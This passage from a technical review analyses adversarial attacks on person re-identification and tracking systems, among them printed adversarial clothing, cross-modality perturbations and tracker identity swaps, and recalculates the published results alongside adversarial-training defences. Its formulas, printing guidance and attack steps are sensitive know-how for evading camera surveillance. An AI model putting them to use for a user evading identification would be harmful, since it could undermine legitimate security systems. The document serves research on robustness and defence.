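This resembles the triplet loss used in training, except that all three images show the same person and are grouped by camera instead of identity. The second term keeps the pattern's effect steady as the wearer moves around in one camera's view, which should help the pattern work at positions the attacker never photographed. But it also keeps images from the same camera easy to match, so an operator with one good crop can still collect the rest of that camera's footage of the person. The objective covers only cameras the attacker has prepared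 for, so the pattern might fail on a newly installed one.

For impersonation, each step adds an image *t* of the chosen target and raises

$$s(o', t) + \lambda_1\, s(o', p') - \lambda_2\, s(o', n')$$

The first and last terms partly conflict, since images that all resemble the target also resemble each other. If two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. The digital tests show a trade-off of this kind. On unseen photographs, one of the two models still ranked the wearer first in 10.4% of searches with an evasion pattern, but in 16.7% to 28.4% with an impersonation pattern.

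### Preparing the pattern for the printer

Wang and colleagues penalise rough patterns with a total variation term. For a pattern δ it is

$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pixel that differs by 3 from the neighbour below it and by 4 from the neighbour to its right adds 5 to the sum. The term favours gradual changes of colour, as does the penalty Ding and colleagues put on their universal pattern, because blur and distance degrade gradual changes less than they degrade fine noise.

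To deal with changing light and poor focus, the program randomly brightens, darkens or blurs the photographs at each step. If φ stands for this random change, the complete evasion objective is

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{P}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(\varphi(o)', \varphi(n)') - \beta\, s(\varphi(o)', \varphi(p)')\big] + \kappa\, TV(\delta)$$

The average runs over random triplets and random changes, so a pattern that works only in one kind of light scores badly. The set ℙ of allowed colours excludes very bright and saturated ones. The team first tried a standard penalty for unprintable colours but could not balance it against the other terms. The published impersonation formula, which is maximised, has a plus sign before the roughness term. This is presumably a misprint, because it would reward rough patterns.

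A mask shapes the pattern like a logo or graffiti so that people will take it for decoration. Wang and colleagues do not report asking anyone whether it looks like decoration.

The program also warps the pattern to match the angle of each photograph. But a perspective warp treats the print as flat, and the objective doesn't account for creases or an arm across the chest. Whether the attack still works when the fabric folds therefore depends on luck and on how smooth the pattern is.

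### The test on campus streets

The team filmed 30 people with three cameras on campus streets and cropped 10,800 images from the footage. They attacked two models that had not been trained on the attack. Model A learned both to classify identities and to decide whether two images match, and model B learned only to classify identities.

In the digital test, all 30 people served as attackers, and the program pasted the patterns into their photographs. On photographs not used to create the patterns, model A's rank-1 accuracy was 4.2%.

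For the physical test, five of the 30 people attached printed patterns to their clothes and posed at 14 points in each camera's view, roughly 5 to 10 m away. Each search used one photograph as the query, and the gallery held 12 photographs of the wearer from the other cameras. The team ran 100 searches for each point. They tested evasion on model A and impersonation on model B.

According to the paper's summary, evasion reduced rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%. In the impersonation test, the model ranked the target first in 47.1% of searches, with an mAP of 67.9%.

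The published distances and angles, measured from the third camera, work out to a regular grid. These are the rank-1 scores under evasion at each point, so a low figure is a success for the wearer:

| Distance to the side | 4 m ahead | 5 m ahead | 6 m ahead | 7 m ahead | 8 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3.6 m | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 5.4 m | – | 20% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

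The model found the wearer in 16% of searches on each of the two inner lines and in 50% on the outer line. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's two weakest points to larger angles and longer distances, which make the print harder for a camera to see. That is plausible, but the impersonation results do not support it. If the outer line hid the print, impersonation should have failed there too, but it succeeded in 50% of searches there, compared with 44% and 48% on the inner lines. This may be because impersonation was tested on a different model, or the differences between lines may partly be chance.

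### Recalculating the headline figures

The 14 evasion scores average 25.7%, but the same table gives their average as 27.1%. Every score is a multiple of 20%, even though each point had 100 searches. The most likely explanation is that, at each point, the model either always found a particular wearer or never did. The test then has only 70 separate outcomes, one for each wearer at each point. The model found the wearer in 18 of them, or 25.7%. The printed 27.1% would be 19 of 70, a difference of one outcome.

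It is much smaller than the sampling uncertainty. Even if the 70 outcomes were independent, the margin of error would be about ±10 points.

A more serious problem is that the starting figure of 87.9% is model A's rank-1 accuracy on the unaltered photographs of all 30 people, not a result of the physical test. The table also lists how far rank-1 accuracy fell at each point. At every point, the fall and the remaining score add up to 100%, so the model found all five wearers every time without the pattern. The physical result is a fall from 100% to about 26%, which is larger than the advertised one. The text gives the average fall as 62.2%, which mixes the two tests by subtracting 25.7 from 87.9. Two surveys, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), repeat the fall from 87.9% to 27.1%.

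Printing still weakened the attack considerably. Rank-1 accuracy on model A was about six times as high as in the digital test. The average similarity between the wearer's images fell by 0.144, from 0.836 to 0.692, compared with a fall of 0.397, to 0.479, in the digital test. A system with a fixed similarity threshold of, say, 0.65 would still have matched the wearer at all 14 points on average.

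A human operator looking past the first result might also have found the wearer more often than the rank-1 scores suggest. At the four points where no wearer ranked first, mAP was still between 15.9% and 18.9%. With 12 correct images in the gallery, an average precision of 16% could mean, for example, that three ranked second, third and fourth and the rest were far down the list. Wang and colleagues give no rank-10 scores for the physical test. In the digital test on model A, 16.7% of searches had a correct image in the first ten results, four times the share with one in first place.

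The impersonation figures are also incomplete, because the team's definition requires the wearer to drop out of the first results, and the physical scores show only how the target ranked. In the digital test on model B, between 41.7% and 50.4% of searches still returned the wearer among the first ten, so an operator would often have seen both people.

### No other shirt for comparison

The only control in the physical test was the same person without a pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the optimisation and how much from wearing any large print.

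For evasion, this gap may matter less than it seems. A random print would appear in both the query and gallery images, and a distinctive logo in both would probably make the wearer easier to match. An ordinary print is therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 26%, though testing one would have settled the question with little effort.

The gap matters more for impersonation because re-ID models rely heavily on clothing, so someone who simply dresses in the target's colours might also rank close to the target. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 47.1% required an adversarial pattern.

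Some studies of detectors include controls without an adversarial pattern. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), the wearers also put on ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern. *AdvTiles* (2026) used ordinary camouflage, which had almost no effect on the detector.

### Several sightings of the same person

A person who crosses a city passes many cameras, and one correct match may be enough to locate them. If the system has a 27.1% chance of finding the wearer at each sighting, and the sightings are independent, the chance of at least one match in five is

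$$1 - (1 - 0.271)^5 = 0.79$$

It is 47% after two sightings and 96% after ten. With the corrected average of 25.7%, the figure for five is 77%.

However, the sightings are probably not independent. The wearer has the same build, hair and print at every camera, so a pattern that works poorly on one person will tend to fail repeatedly. At the extreme, the pattern might always fail for 27.1% of wearers and always work for the others, in which case five sightings would carry no more risk for the wearer than one. Neighbouring video frames are even more alike, so a hundred frames from one camera amount to far fewer than a hundred independent chances. Systems that average over a whole tracklet complicate the calculation further.

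The wearer's route also affects the chance of a match. The next table uses the grid above to estimate the chance of at least one match for someone who walks past every measured point on a line. The last column assumes that any wearer the system finds at an easier point is also found at the harder ones.

| Line walked | Independent sightings | Same wearers found each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m to the side | 59% | 20% |
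| 3.6 m to the side | 64% | 40% |
| 5.4 m to the side | 96% | 80% |

The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Results for individual wearers would show where, but Wang and colleagues do not give them. A tester should record those results and report the share of whole walks on which the system never found the person.

### Physical tests since 2019

Few teams have followed *advPattern* with physical attacks on re-ID. It was the only earlier one that Su, Li and Gong (2024) knew of when they wrote *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*. Their attack targets systems that match colour images with infrared images taken at night. They used a generator to produce patterns without access to the target model, then made camouflage-style clothes from the patterns. Three people wore the clothes indoors and outdoors.

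The gallery contained 20 people, six filmed by the team and 14 from a public dataset. In 20 tests per person in each search direction, the model ranked the right person first in 70% to 85% of tests with ordinary clothes and in none with the printed clothes. The right person was in the first five in 100% of tests with ordinary clothes and in 5% to 15% with the printed clothes. Random ordering would have put the right person in the first five in 25% of tests, so the printed clothes made the wearers look like somebody else.

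The reason is less clear. The written description does not specify whether the wearers had the same clothes on in the colour and infrared images. If they did not, the change could account for part of the effect. Su and colleagues also did not test ordinary camouflage, but a digital comparison supports them. On one dataset, rank-1 accuracy was 47.50% with no patch, 44.57% with a patch generated without the edge information that drives the attack, and 1.13% with the full attack.

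*DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary purple shoulder bag instead of an adversarial pattern. It is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training images before the developers train the model. An image generator adds purple bags to some of these images, and the trained model then matches anyone carrying such a bag to a person the attacker has chosen. The bag has no special effect on a model trained on unaltered images.

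The team photographed 141 volunteers with and without the bag, a far larger group than in the other two tests. They trained six models on a poisoned version of Market-1501. The chosen person appeared in the first ten results in 69.4% to 94.4% of searches, depending on the model. Realistic bags made the attack more successful. On one model, the full method had a success rate of 69.4%, compared with 43.8% for pasting a picture of the bag into the training images.

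The evidence that the bag hides its wearer is weaker. On the same photographs, clean models found the right person in the first ten results in only 15% to 61% of searches, so the accuracy of some of them could not fall much further. Sun and colleagues also ran a test with 50 computer-generated people, on which a clean model scored 89.8%. With the bag, the chosen person came up in 56.0% of searches, but the wearer still appeared in the first ten results in 86.3%.

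The patch by Claudel and colleagues dates from March 2026. Their paper's title refers to facial re-identification, and they tested impersonation on photographs of celebrities' faces, where it succeeded in 27% of trials against the face recognition model FaceNet. They tested evasion on whole-body images of pedestrians. They did not print any of the patches, so the results do not show how the attack works on clothing.

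Two of their digital results, on texture and size, also matter for printed patches. They considered the strongest patch hard to print because of its harsh texture, so they also made natural-looking versions. In their black-box test on a ResNet-50, the harsh patch reduced mAP from 72% to 0.4%, the natural-looking one to 43%, and a random patch to 68%. Making the patch three times smaller raised mAP from 0.3% to 60%. A small, natural-looking print would therefore lose most of the attack's effect if the wearer didn't know the target model.

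### When people change their clothes anyway

Ordinary re-ID tests assume that people keep the same clothes on. Researchers studying searches over longer periods use datasets in which people change clothes. PRCC, for example, contains 221 people, each in two outfits, filmed by three cameras. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) distinguishes a same-clothes test, a changed-clothes test, and a general test in which the gallery contains both same-clothes and changed-clothes images.

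Changing clothes is itself a strong attack. In *Learning to Balance* (2024), most models exceeded 96% rank-1 accuracy on the PRCC dataset when people wore the same clothes, but an ordinary baseline called BoT reached only 44.92% when they had changed. *MEVID* (2022) found an even larger gap for models that compare video sequences. The best scores were 56.6% when people wore the same outfit and about 5% when they wore a different one.

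*advPattern* requires the model's weights and photographs from every camera position to reduce rank-1 accuracy to about 26%. Changing jackets requires neither and may cause more than half as large a drop, although the tests used different people, models and galleries. Wang and colleagues exclude a change of clothes because they think it would attract attention. That is reasonable for someone walking from one camera to the next, but less so for a search that covers several days, since few people wear the same shirt all week.

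Developers can train a model to depend less on clothing. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022) introduced CAL, a widely used method that penalises the encoder during training if its features help to predict what someone is wearing. The encoder then has to rely more on cues such as body shape and hair. CAL reaches 55.2% rank-1 accuracy on the PRCC dataset with changed clothes, according to *Try Harder* (2025), and *MSP-ReID* (2026) reports about ten points more for its own model. But *Learning to Balance* found no clear advantage for such specialised models over ordinary ones, so a vendor's claim that a product ignores clothing should be tested separately.

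A model that ignored all clothing would be hard to fool with a printed shirt, because the print would barely change the embedding, but training only teaches a model to ignore the kinds of clothes in its training images. An attacker with access to the model's weights could search for a print that affects the features it still uses, perhaps by drawing false edges that change the apparent outline of the torso. There seems to be no published test of an adversarial print on a model trained to ignore clothing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

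A simple experiment could compare the adversarial print with an ordinary change of clothes. The same people would walk the same route in their own shirt, a different plain shirt, a shirt with a random print and one with the adversarial print. The tester would then search for each person with an ordinary re-identification model and with one designed to recognise people who have changed clothes. To cover searches over several days, the tester would also compare images across outfits. If the adversarial print hides people no better than the plain shirt in that comparison, it has no advantage over changing clothes.

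The tester should also retrain a copy of the model on images of people wearing the print. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of how to hide bystanders from smart glasses, warns that testing only against a fixed recogniser can badly underestimate how identifiable people remain. An operator who knows what the shirt looks like could retrain the model in the same way, or just search for the shirt.

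## Attacks on infrared, video and tracking systems

Researchers usually test attacks such as altered image crops and printed shirts on individual colour images. Camera networks also film in infrared at night, combine many frames of one person and link tracks automatically, and each of these changes what an attacker has to achieve.

### Matching colour images with infrared ones

At night, many cameras switch to near-infrared, which records how strongly surfaces reflect light that people can't see. Thermal cameras record heat. Neither shows colour, and a black coat can look pale in near-infrared if its dye reflects that light. Visible-infrared re-ID trains a model to give similar embeddings to colour and infrared images of the same person, so the model has to rely less on colour and more on features that appear in both, such as build, outline and bags.

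An attack designed for colour images may be weaker against a model that matches colour images with infrared ones. Gong, Huang and Chen found in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* that most metric attacks on re-ID work by disturbing colour. Greyscale conversion can remove most of such a disturbance. For example, if a perturbation raises a pixel's red value by 8 and lowers its green value by 4, its grey value under the standard formula, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, changes by only 0.04. An infrared image is not a greyscale copy of a colour image, but a model that matches the two learns to ignore much of the colour information that greyscale conversion discards.

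### One perturbation for both kinds of image

Two papers at the NeurIPS 2024 conference attacked visible-infrared models, and each claimed to be the first to do so. Gong, Zhong and colleagues, in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, learned one universal perturbation for colour and infrared queries. Their method, CMPS, works as follows:

1. Start with random noise and add it to a batch of colour images.
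2. Change the noise by a small step so that each altered image moves away from the average embedding of the same person's infrared images and towards that of another person's greyscale images.
3. Add the updated noise to a batch of infrared images. Change it again so that these move away from the same person's greyscale average and towards another person's colour average.
4. Repeat with new batches, converting about 20% of the images to greyscale at random.

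For colour images, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(f, c^-) - d(f, c^+) + 0.5\big)$$

where *f* is the embedding of the altered image, *c⁺* the average for the same person and *c⁻* the average for the other person. Like the mis-ranking loss, this turns the triplet loss around, and it reaches zero when the other person is closer by at least 0.5. The published update adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise this loss and improve the match, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

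The "synergy" in the name refers to both steps adding their gradients to the same running total. A change that helps the attack on both colour and infrared images accumulates, while one that helps on colour images but hurts equally on infrared ones cancels out.

The main tests used two datasets, SYSU-MM01 and RegDB. SYSU-MM01 has 395 people for training and 95 for testing, filmed by four colour and two near-infrared cameras. RegDB has ten colour and ten thermal images of each of 412 people. The table shows results for AGW, a standard visible-infrared model, when the colour query images are altered within the default perturbation budget of 8. Col.+Del. combines a universal perturbation with a colour change, and comes from the team that trained on virtual people.

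| Attack | SYSU-MM01 rank-1 | SYSU-MM01 rank-20 | RegDB rank-1 | RegDB rank-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.50% | 92.14% | 70.05% | 91.55% |
| PGD on the class prediction | 39.14% | 85.42% | 62.14% | 85.10% |
| Metric attack | 25.79% | 57.96% | 29.34% | 61.44% |
| Local colour change | 8.42% | 27.98% | 12.65% | 34.02% |
| Col.+Del. | 3.23% | 20.15% | 5.12% | 22.10% |
| CMPS | 1.11% | 16.14% | 2.29% | 18.35% |

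An automatic system that accepts the nearest image would almost always fail under CMPS. An operator who viewed 20 results would still find the person in about one search in six. On LLCM, a dataset filmed in low light, CMPS reduced a third model's rank-1 accuracy to 5.83% and its rank-20 accuracy to 27.56%.

The low scores are good evidence that the models are vulnerable, but the ranking of the attacks is less reliable. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image could reuse the universal one, so a properly run per-image attack should do at least as much damage with the same budget. The metric attack, which left rank-1 accuracy at 25.79%, must have been much weaker than it could have been. The local colour change also cut rank-1 accuracy from 70.49% to 10.51% on thermal queries, which have no colour, so dependence on colour cannot fully explain the attack's success.

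Much of the drop in accuracy under CMPS comes from the older attack it extends, a universal attack on image retrieval. That attack alone reduced AGW to 5.09% rank-1 accuracy on SYSU-MM01 and 5.53% on RegDB. Adding the greyscale images and shared gradients lowered these scores to 1.31% and 1.93%.

The budget matters far more. Gong and colleagues tested AGW on RegDB at four budgets:

| Rank-1 after the attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
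|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered colour query | 32.7% | 9.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Altered thermal query | 40.5% | 13.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

CMPS also transfers between models. A perturbation computed on AGW reduced the mAP of DDAG, another visible-infrared model, to 3.41% on SYSU-MM01, compared with 1.84% for one computed on DDAG itself. Across IDE, PCB and a ResNet-18, transferred perturbations succeeded in 77.5% to 88.3% of cases, 1.3 to 4.7 points more than Col.+Del.

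CMPS adds the same perturbation to colour and infrared images, which could make the attack detectable. An infrared camera records one brightness value per pixel, and software copies it into the red, green and blue channels so that the network can read it. A perturbation that changes the three copies differently adds faint colours that the camera could not have recorded. A system could detect this by checking whether the channels are equal.

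*Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification*, the second NeurIPS paper, reports even lower scores, but they are harder to interpret. Yang, Liu and colleagues, who are not the team behind Col.+Del., add one universal perturbation to colour images and another to infrared images. They also insert modules into the network that emphasise certain frequencies and regions, and train with a loss that drives colour and infrared embeddings apart. AGW's rank-1 accuracy on RegDB falls to 0.49%, which is what a random ordering would give, since each person has ten of the 2,060 gallery images.

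The noise alone reduced rank-1 accuracy to 16.67% on SYSU-MM01 and 33.00% on RegDB, and the modules and the loss account for the rest of the drop. If the modules stay in the network during the test, the final scores come from a modified network, and an attacker who can only alter images could not make that modification. Yang and colleagues also give no perturbation budget.

The two papers also report different results for older attacks. Both list the same clean scores for AGW, but its rank-1 accuracy on RegDB under PGD is 62.14% in one paper and 29.37% in the other. A tester should rerun the older attacks instead of copying either figure.

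All of these experiments altered digital images. In the only physical test of this kind described so far, Su and colleagues tested printed camouflage on three people.

Both NeurIPS attacks also assume that the target matches colour images with infrared ones, which an outside attacker may not know. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*. They aim to alter images to fool models that search one kind of image, models that match two kinds and models that combine several. They say earlier attack research had not examined models that combine several kinds.

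### Averaging over a tracklet

A video re-ID system compares tracklets instead of single images. The simplest method computes an embedding for every frame and takes the mean. If an attacker alters *k* of *n* frames and shifts each of those embeddings by the same vector *s*, the mean moves by

$$\Delta = \frac{k}{n}\,s$$

Altering 2 of 10 frames moves the mean by a fifth of the shift in each frame, if the frames all shift in the same direction. Suppose that shift has length 1.0, the correct gallery tracklet is 0.4 from the query, and the nearest stranger is 0.9 away. The mean moves by 0.2, so the correct tracklet ends up at most 0.6 away and the stranger at least 0.7 away, and the right person still ranks first. With three altered frames, the correct tracklet could be as far as 0.7 away and the stranger as near as 0.6, so the stranger can rank first. If the frames shift in different directions,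 the effects partly cancel and the attacker must alter more frames.

Averaging gives no such protection if the attacker alters every frame, for example by adding a universal perturbation to a video feed. A printed pattern also appears in most frames, though its effect varies as the wearer turns.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the system combines frames. Many models weight frames by their apparent usefulness. If the two altered frames get a weight of 0.3 each instead of 0.1, the mean moves by 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the system doesn't scale the frame embeddings to equal length before averaging them, an attacker may be able to lengthen a few until they dominate the mean.

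Measurements of attacks on video re-ID are hard to find. *Adversarial Self-Attack Defense and Spatial-Temporal Relation Mining for Visible-Infrared Video Person Re-Identification* (2023) studies video, but its "self-attack" is a training technique that helps the model cope with variation in a person's appearance. The earlier attacks it discusses, such as *advPattern* and the mis-ranking generator, target single images, so their scores don't show how a video system would perform. To measure that, a tester can attack 1, 2, 5 and then all frames of each 10-frame tracklet and plot accuracy against the number of frames attacked.

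### Making two people swap identities

A tracker follows everyone in one camera's view and gives each person a number. FairMOT, a widely studied tracker, predicts where each person will be in the next frame from their position and speed. It then compares every track with every detected person using

$$\text{cost} = \lambda\, d_{\text{motion}} + (1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{appearance}}$$

The tracker measures the distance between predicted and detected positions and the distance between re-ID embeddings. It then chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total cost.

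When two people cross, their positions are almost equally plausible for both tracks, so appearance decides. In this example, λ is 0.5 and an attack changes only the embeddings:

| Pairing | Motion | Appearance before | Appearance after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each track with its own person | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Each track with the other person | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

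After the attack, the swap takes less effort to sustain and tends to last. The tracker updates each track's stored appearance as a moving average, *αa + (1 − α)f*, where *a* is the stored embedding and *f* the new one. With α = 0.9, the original person's appearance makes up only 35% of the stored embedding after ten frames and 12% after 20. The predicted position also follows the wrong person as the two walk apart. By contrast, hiding someone for a few frames often achieves little, because the tracker keeps a lost track for perhaps 30 frames and resumes it when the person reappears.

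*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this weakness in an attack called TraSw. The attack moves the embeddings of two people away from the stored appearance of their own tracks and towards that of each other's. It also shifts each person's detected box towards the other's predicted position. TraSw alters a frame in up to 60 small steps and continues on later frames until the tracker makes a mistake, up to a limit of 20 frames.

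The attack starts only when a track has lasted at least ten frames and the person's box overlaps somebody else's enough. The shared area must be more than 20% of the area the two boxes cover together, which for boxes of equal size means sharing about a third of each. Lin and colleagues compared TraSw with an attack that hides the person from the detector under the same conditions:

| Dataset | Tracker | Success by hiding | Success of TraSw | Frames altered by TraSw |
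|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | FairMOT | 92.80% | 93.28% | 4.25 |
| 2DMOT15 | ByteTrack | 85.09% | 89.88% | 4.09 |
| MOT17 | FairMOT | 82.83% | 91.03% | 4.74 |
| MOT17 | ByteTrack | 70.35% | 91.06% | 4.17 |
| MOT20 | FairMOT | 83.99% | 96.46% | 3.94 |
| MOT20 | ByteTrack | 61.93% | 94.84% | 3.46 |

Random noise succeeded less than 15% of the time. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 95% with four frames on average, but the rate exceeded 95% only against FairMOT on the crowded MOT20 footage. The average frame counts include only successful attacks. Against FairMOT, TraSw succeeded in 14% to 19% of cases when limited to one frame, and in 63% to 75% when limited to five frames, which last a fifth of a second at 25 frames per second.

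In most scenes, about 80% of people met the overlap condition, so a 93% success rate among them is about 75% of all tracks. An attack counts as successful if the original track no longer follows the person, so the table includes broken tracks as well as full swaps.

Trackers can be attacked through their bounding boxes as well as their re-ID embeddings. ByteTrack doesn't use re-ID embeddings, so TraSw attacked only its boxes. On FairMOT, attacking only the embeddings succeeded in 84.8% of cases on MOT20 within 20 frames, while attacking only the boxes succeeded in 94.0%. A more robust re-ID model would therefore not be enough to protect a tracker like FairMOT.

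The attacker needs the tracker's weights and the ability to alter the live feed. Lin and colleagues tested only trackers that link detections frame by frame. They left for later work tracking across several cameras and trackers that process a whole recording, which can go back and correct a bad link.

### What travel times would catch

A system that links people across cameras can also check whether a match is physically possible. If a match links sightings 40 seconds apart from cameras 600 m apart, the person would have had to travel at 54 km/h, so the system can reject the match if the route is a footpath. This check would catch some impersonations and remove some of the strangers that an evasion attack moves up the list of matches.

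Filtering out images from implausible places and times also makes evasion harder. If an attack pushes the correct image down to position 2,001, and only one image in 200 comes from a plausible place and time, about ten of the 2,000 images of other people ranked above it remain. The correct image then rises to about 11th.

But the check can't detect a swap between two people who cross paths, because they leave the same spot at the same moment and both arrive at the next camera at a believable time. To catch the swap, the system would have to compare each person's appearance before and after the crossing. A missed match is also hard to notice, unless the person should have passed a particular camera, such as one at a tunnel's only exit. The limits must also allow for bicycles, trains and inaccurate camera clocks. None of the infrared or tracking attacks above was tested on a system with such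 checks.

### Searching by description

Some systems compare the embedding of a typed description with the embeddings of images. In principle, a metric attack could alter a picture of someone in a red jacket so that its embedding moves away from the embedding of "red jacket". Tests of this attack on person search are hard to find, and two papers whose titles suggest they include such tests do something else.

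*Person Text-Image Matching via Text-Feature Interpretability Embedding and External Attack Node Implantation* (2022) adds an artificial source of disturbance inside the network during training to help the model handle varied descriptions and images. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* uses text to build its perturbations, but it attacks searches that start from an image. Neither result shows how often an altered image would escape a search by description.

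## Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set, labelled with the people they really show. The training loss rises whenever the model places an attacked image far from other images of the same person. Published re-ID defences of this kind differ mainly in how they produce the attacked images, and this choice largely determines whether the defence works.

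### Attacking a frozen model once

Bai and colleagues proposed the first trained defence for re-ID, which has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on clean images.
2. Freeze its weights and use a metric attack to make an altered copy of the training set.
3. Train a new model on the clean and altered images together.
4. Use the new model in place of the old one.

On Market-1501 gallery images altered with a budget of 5, the old ResNet-50 had an mAP of 0.367% and the new one had 74.14%. On clean images, mAP fell from 77.52% to 76.69%. It fell further for a ResNet-50 trained with triplet loss, from 67.86% to 59.87%.

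The test was flawed because Bai and colleagues computed the perturbations on the old model, then used the same altered gallery to test both models. This was a white-box attack on the old model, but the new model was tested on perturbations made for a different network, which were of the kind used in its training. An attacker who knew about the defence would have computed new perturbations on the new model.

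Retraining can make a model resist old perturbations while leaving it just as vulnerable to new ones. Suppose a model adds the values of two pixels to produce a one-number embedding. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05, the best attack raises both pixels and shifts the embedding by 0.10. Now suppose retraining produces a model that subtracts the second pixel from the first. The old perturbation has no effect because the two changes cancel out, but an attacker can still shift the new embedding by 0.10 by raising the first pixel and lowering the second.

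Bouniot and colleagues reproduced the defence and attacked the retrained model directly. The next table gives their mAP scores on Market-1501 with a budget of 5 and Euclidean distance. They call the method with a frozen model "Offline", and the two online models are their own defences.

| Model | No attack | Single guide | Self Metric | Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.02% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
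| Offline training | 70.11% | 2.57% | 1.66% | 0.58% |
| Online training, no extra guides | 68.08% | 21.67% | 25.92% | 11.77% |
| Online training, sampled guides | 69.95% | 26.33% | 29.45% | 16.76% |

Offline training lowered clean mAP by six points in this reproduction and gave no useful protection. The defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one under two of the three attacks.

The method helps against an attacker who has only an ordinary surrogate. When Bai and colleagues used three other ordinary models to alter the gallery, the original ResNet-50 kept between 24.72% and 38.68% mAP, while the retrained one kept between 70.46% and 72.65%. However, an attacker could retrain a surrogate using the same four steps, and the paper doesn't test this.

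### Attacking the model as it learns

Online adversarial training makes new attacked images for every batch, using the model's current weights. Madry and colleagues had developed the method for classifiers, and Bouniot and colleagues adapted it to re-ID. If *D* is the objective of the metric attack, *L* the ordinary training loss and θ the model's weights, each update has two parts:

$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_\theta(x+\delta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\hat{\delta})$$

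The first part of adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most damages the current model, and the second adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. In the two-pixel example, if the model learned to subtract the pixels, the next batch would include an attack on that subtraction. Shifting the model's sensitivity to another direction therefore no longer helps, so training has to make the embedding less sensitive in every direction the attack can find.

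Metric attacks complicate this procedure because many of them need another image of the same person, which a random batch may not contain. Bouniot and colleagues therefore sample such images, called guides, from the training set for each image they attack. They call the method guide-sampling online adversarial training (GOAT). Their stronger version uses the Furthest-Negative Attack with four images of the same person and one image of somebody else, the farthest in the batch. Their simpler version uses the Self Metric Attack, which needs no guides.

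The sampled guides raised mAP under the Furthest-Negative Attack from 11.77% to 16.76%. They also helped against the other two attacks, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attack used in training. The pattern was the same with cosine distance, but the best model's mAP under attack was only 13.41%. On the Duke dataset, its mAP under attack was 14.12% with Euclidean distance.

These scores are low, but they come from attacks on the defended model itself. An undefended model scores close to zero under the same attacks, so online training gives partial protection.

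### Defending against one perturbation for every image

Yang, Weng and colleagues, who had earlier trained universal perturbations with the help of virtual people, turned the method into a defence in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*. They start with an attack that combines a universal perturbation with a fixed colour change. This change replaces each colour with a nearby one throughout the image to imitate the difference between two cameras.

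They learn this attack on an ordinary model called IDE, then keep it fixed while they train the defended model:

1. Draw 64 real images and apply the attack to a random half of them. Calculate the training loss on the clean and altered images, and take a trial step that would lower it.
2. Draw 64 computer-generated images from PersonX, alter half of them in the same way, and calculate the loss of the trial model.
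3. Return to the original weights and change them to lower the sum of the two losses.

The second loss favours updates that also help on unfamiliar images, as in the meta-learned attacks. On Market-1501 with a budget of 8, the combined attack reduced the undefended model from 78.2% to 0.4% mAP. The defended model scored 75.5% on clean images and 31.7% under attack. Ordinary training on real images and their altered copies gave only 10.2% under attack. Mixing in the virtual images raised this to 21.3%, and adding meta-learning raised it to 31.7%. When real images from MSMT17 replaced the virtual ones in meta-learning, the score was 16.4%.

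The defended model also scored 72.1% under the mis-ranking generator and 50.2% under the Self Metric Attack. But Yang and colleagues describe the attacks in this test as coming from the ordinary IDE model, so they seem to have repeated the mistake made in evaluating the offline defence. The scores are therefore best read as evidence about transferred attacks.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They learned the combined attack a second time on PCB, the model that divides the body into strips. This version was weaker than the first against the undefended IDE model, leaving 4.4% mAP instead of 0.4%, but stronger against the defended model, leaving 16.9% instead of 31.7%. The defended model had probably become used to the perturbation it trained on, and a perturbation computed on its own weights could do more damage than either of these.

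The protection also depends on the attack's budget. The model trained with a budget of 8 kept 53.1% mAP under the combined attack at a budget of 4, but only 4.3% at 12. If a vendor reports a score only at the training budget, the model may therefore do much worse at larger budgets.

### Changing the strength of the attack during training

Wei, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called DAS in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy*. Zhou and colleagues describe its main idea as a dynamic attack budget, so the limit on the perturbation changes during training. This may keep the model from adapting to a single strength of attack.

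In the published comparison, DAS scored 12.70% mAP on Market-1501 under the Furthest-Negative Attack with a budget of 8, compared with 8.57% for online training. On Duke, it scored 11.15%, compared with 7.47%. The varying budget improved mAP under attack without lowering clean mAP below that of online training on either dataset.

### Four additions to online training

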